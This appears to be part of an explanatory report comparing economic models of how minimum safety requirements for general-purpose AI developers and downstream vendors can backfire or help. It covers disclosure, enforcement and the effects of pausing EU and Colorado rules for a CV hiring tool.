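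Rules for both firms can still backfire if G's floor is too low. With a floor of 0.4 for the product and 0.10 for G, G would earn 0.19 by doing the minimum, so it would still cut its work. With a floor of 0.12 for G, doing the minimum would earn it slightly less than the 0.1875 it would earn by adding 0.25, so it would go back to adding 0.25. In this example, requiring G to do what it would have done anyway prevents backfiring at every level of the product floor.

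Both firms gain if the regulator sets G's floor slightly above its no-rule level and raises the product's floor by twice as much. For example, with floors of 0.3 and 0.6, each firm earns 0.21. With floors of 0.75 and 1.5, each earns 0.1875, the same as with no rule. The proof also requires that safety and performance not lower each other's cost too much. If they do, the market may already reward joint investment well enough.

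Laufer and his colleagues also solved one game that includes performance for 105,651 pairs of floors. Some pairs backfired, while others benefited both firms. Every pair used the same costs and the same equal split of revenue, so they examined one example in detail and did not test a wide range of markets.

A second set of 49,686 simulations varied the revenue split and let the firms bargain over it once they knew the rule. Backfiring still occurred under all three methods of bargaining, but only for a narrow range of rules and with modest losses of safety. Mutual gains occurred over a wider range. In the 2025 version of the paper, backfiring becomes rarer as G's share shrinks. If G receives 20% of the revenue in the safety-only game, only floors between 0.45 and 0.5 backfire.

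### A rival model in which weak rules do nothing

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells to several competing firms and bargains with them over access fees. Accidents cost the firms money, and each additional safety investment reduces accidents by less than the last. In this model, a weak minimum safety requirement for the firms has no effect, and a stricter one never reduces anyone's safety investment as long as the firms stay in the market.

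Tsoy attributes the difference to the other paper's simple quadratic costs and its lack of direct modelling of competition and bargaining. The difference seems to depend mainly on how D responds when G does less. In the PNAS example, D adds 0.25 whatever G does, so G can get D to do more only if a rule requires it. Tsoy's downstream firms aim for a particular level of final safety and already make up any shortfall, so a floor below that level gives the developer no new way to make them do more.

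Upstream rules also have different effects in the two models. In the model by Laufer and his colleagues, requiring more safety from G makes the product safer. In Tsoy's model, downstream firms may respond by doing less, and final safety rises only once the developer's contribution alone exceeds the downstream firms' safety target.

Which model fits the CV tool better depends on the vendor. A vendor whose customers insist on a certain accuracy will probably do more testing when it gets a worse AI model, as Tsoy assumes. A vendor with a fixed testing budget and customers who don't ask for results will behave more like D. Many GovAI FactSheets have no performance figures, which suggests that vendors of the second kind exist but doesn't show how common they are.

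### If D cannot see how safe G's model is

Both models address investment in safety, not disclosure. They assume the downstream firm knows how safe the developer's AI model is before deciding what to add. But Laufer himself writes in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, published in Fast Company Middle East, that a company building on a general-purpose model cannot easily identify the vulnerabilities it inherits. The accountability horizon makes the same problem likely in longer chains.

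Neither paper works out what would happen then, but the PNAS example is simple to extend. Suppose first that D cannot see β₀ but buyers eventually find out how safe the finished product is and pay accordingly. G's free-riding works only if D can see that G has added too little. Here D cannot, so if G secretly adds nothing, D will not add more to compensate, and G loses revenue. Both firms therefore add 0.25, and the floor of 0.4 does no harm.

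The result changes if buyers cannot see G's contribution either and pay only for safety that D can demonstrate. G then earns nothing from safety work and does none. D expects this and adds 0.25, so final safety is only 0.25 without a rule. A floor of 0.4 would now raise safety, because D would supply the full 0.4. But if G could credibly show buyers how safe its model was, both firms would add 0.25 and safety would return to 0.5 without a floor.

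This second case is closer to the problem that disclosure rules are meant to solve, though it is extreme, since buyers usually learn something from accidents, audits or their own tests. It suggests that pausing a duty to disclose could do more damage than the weak safety floor in the original example. If the duty had been the only way to learn about G's work, safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that competition between developers could reduce backfiring, because specialists would choose the developers that had invested enough in safety. Specialists can do this only if they can see enough of the developers' models to compare them.

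### Other limits of the model

The model has not been fitted to data, and Laufer and his colleagues present its results as possibilities, not as measurements of any law's effects. There is no agreed scale on which a CV tool's safety could be scored as 0.4, so nobody can check whether a real rule falls in the harmful range.

The paper offers two comparisons from outside AI. In the 1990s, a US court held the online service Prodigy liable for a user's post partly because it moderated content, while CompuServe, which did not moderate, escaped liability. More recently, Amazon has denied responsibility for fatal crashes involving its delivery contractors, although it set strict terms for their work. In both cases, firms had reasons to leave responsibility to others, but neither case shows that a minimum standard reduced overall safety.

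The model also assumes that D obeys the rule or leaves the market. If G added nothing and D ignored the floor of 0.4, D would add its usual 0.25 and earn 0.0625, compared with 0.04 if it complied. D would therefore break the rule if it expected a penalty of less than 0.0225. If G foresaw this, it would have no reason to free-ride, and safety would stay at 0.5. But if G overestimated enforcement and expected D to comply, safety would fall to 0.25.

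The game also assumes that D can add to G's safety but never reduce it. Hopkins and colleagues found that fine-tuning can undo the fairness of a model designed to be fair, though this compromises other goals. If D can reduce safety, a floor for G would guarantee less about the finished product than the table suggests.

Most of the analysis assumes one specialist, but a general-purpose developer sells to many industries. Suppose G also supplies a customer-service chatbot that no safety rule covers, with the same costs and revenue as the CV tool. Without a floor, G would add 0.5 because it has two sources of revenue, and each product would reach 0.75. A floor of 0.7 for the CV tool alone would lead G to cut its contribution to 0.25. The CV tool's safety would fall slightly, to 0.7, but the chatbot's would fall to 0.5 because no rule would require its maker to make up the difference. G's cut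 is proportionally smaller when it has more customers. With ten such products and a weak floor for one, G would cut its contribution by at most a tenth.

### Pausing one firm's duties or both

The next table shows final safety after a regulator suspends some or all of a pair of floors. The comparison is an inference from Laufer and his colleagues' example, because they do not study pauses. The strict pair requires 0.5 from G and 1.0 from the product. The weak pair requires 0.25 and 0.4, which the firms would meet anyway.

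| What the regulator pauses | Safety, starting from the strict pair | Safety, starting from the weak pair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The product's floor | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| G's floor | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Both floors | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With weak rules, pausing only the safety floor for the developer, G, is worse than pausing everything, because D must still make up for G's cuts. With strict rules, pausing G's floor does not reduce safety, but it moves profit from D to G until D earns nothing. A small vendor in D's position with any other costs would probably leave the market. Pausing the product's floor instead moves profit from G to D, because G must keep investing while D can do less.

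The EU postponed the duties of high-risk providers but kept those of general-purpose developers in force, which most resembles pausing the product's safety floor. In this example, that is the safer floor to pause if only one of the two is paused. But most general-purpose developers' remaining duties concern documentation, not a minimum level of safety, so they may not keep G investing as a floor would.

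Colorado's laws place duties on vendors and employers but may not apply to the company that trained the model. This makes them closer to a rule for D alone, though they don't set a numerical floor either. In the PNAS model, removing such a rule could raise or lower safety, depending on how strict it was. In Tsoy's model, removing a weak rule would have no effect.

A pause with a fixed end date may also affect the developer before the rule returns, because G moves first and cares about the rules that will apply when D sells the product. A developer training a model in 2027 for hiring tools that go on sale in 2028 could start cutting its own safety work during the pause if it expects the 2028 rules to be weak and to apply only to the vendor.
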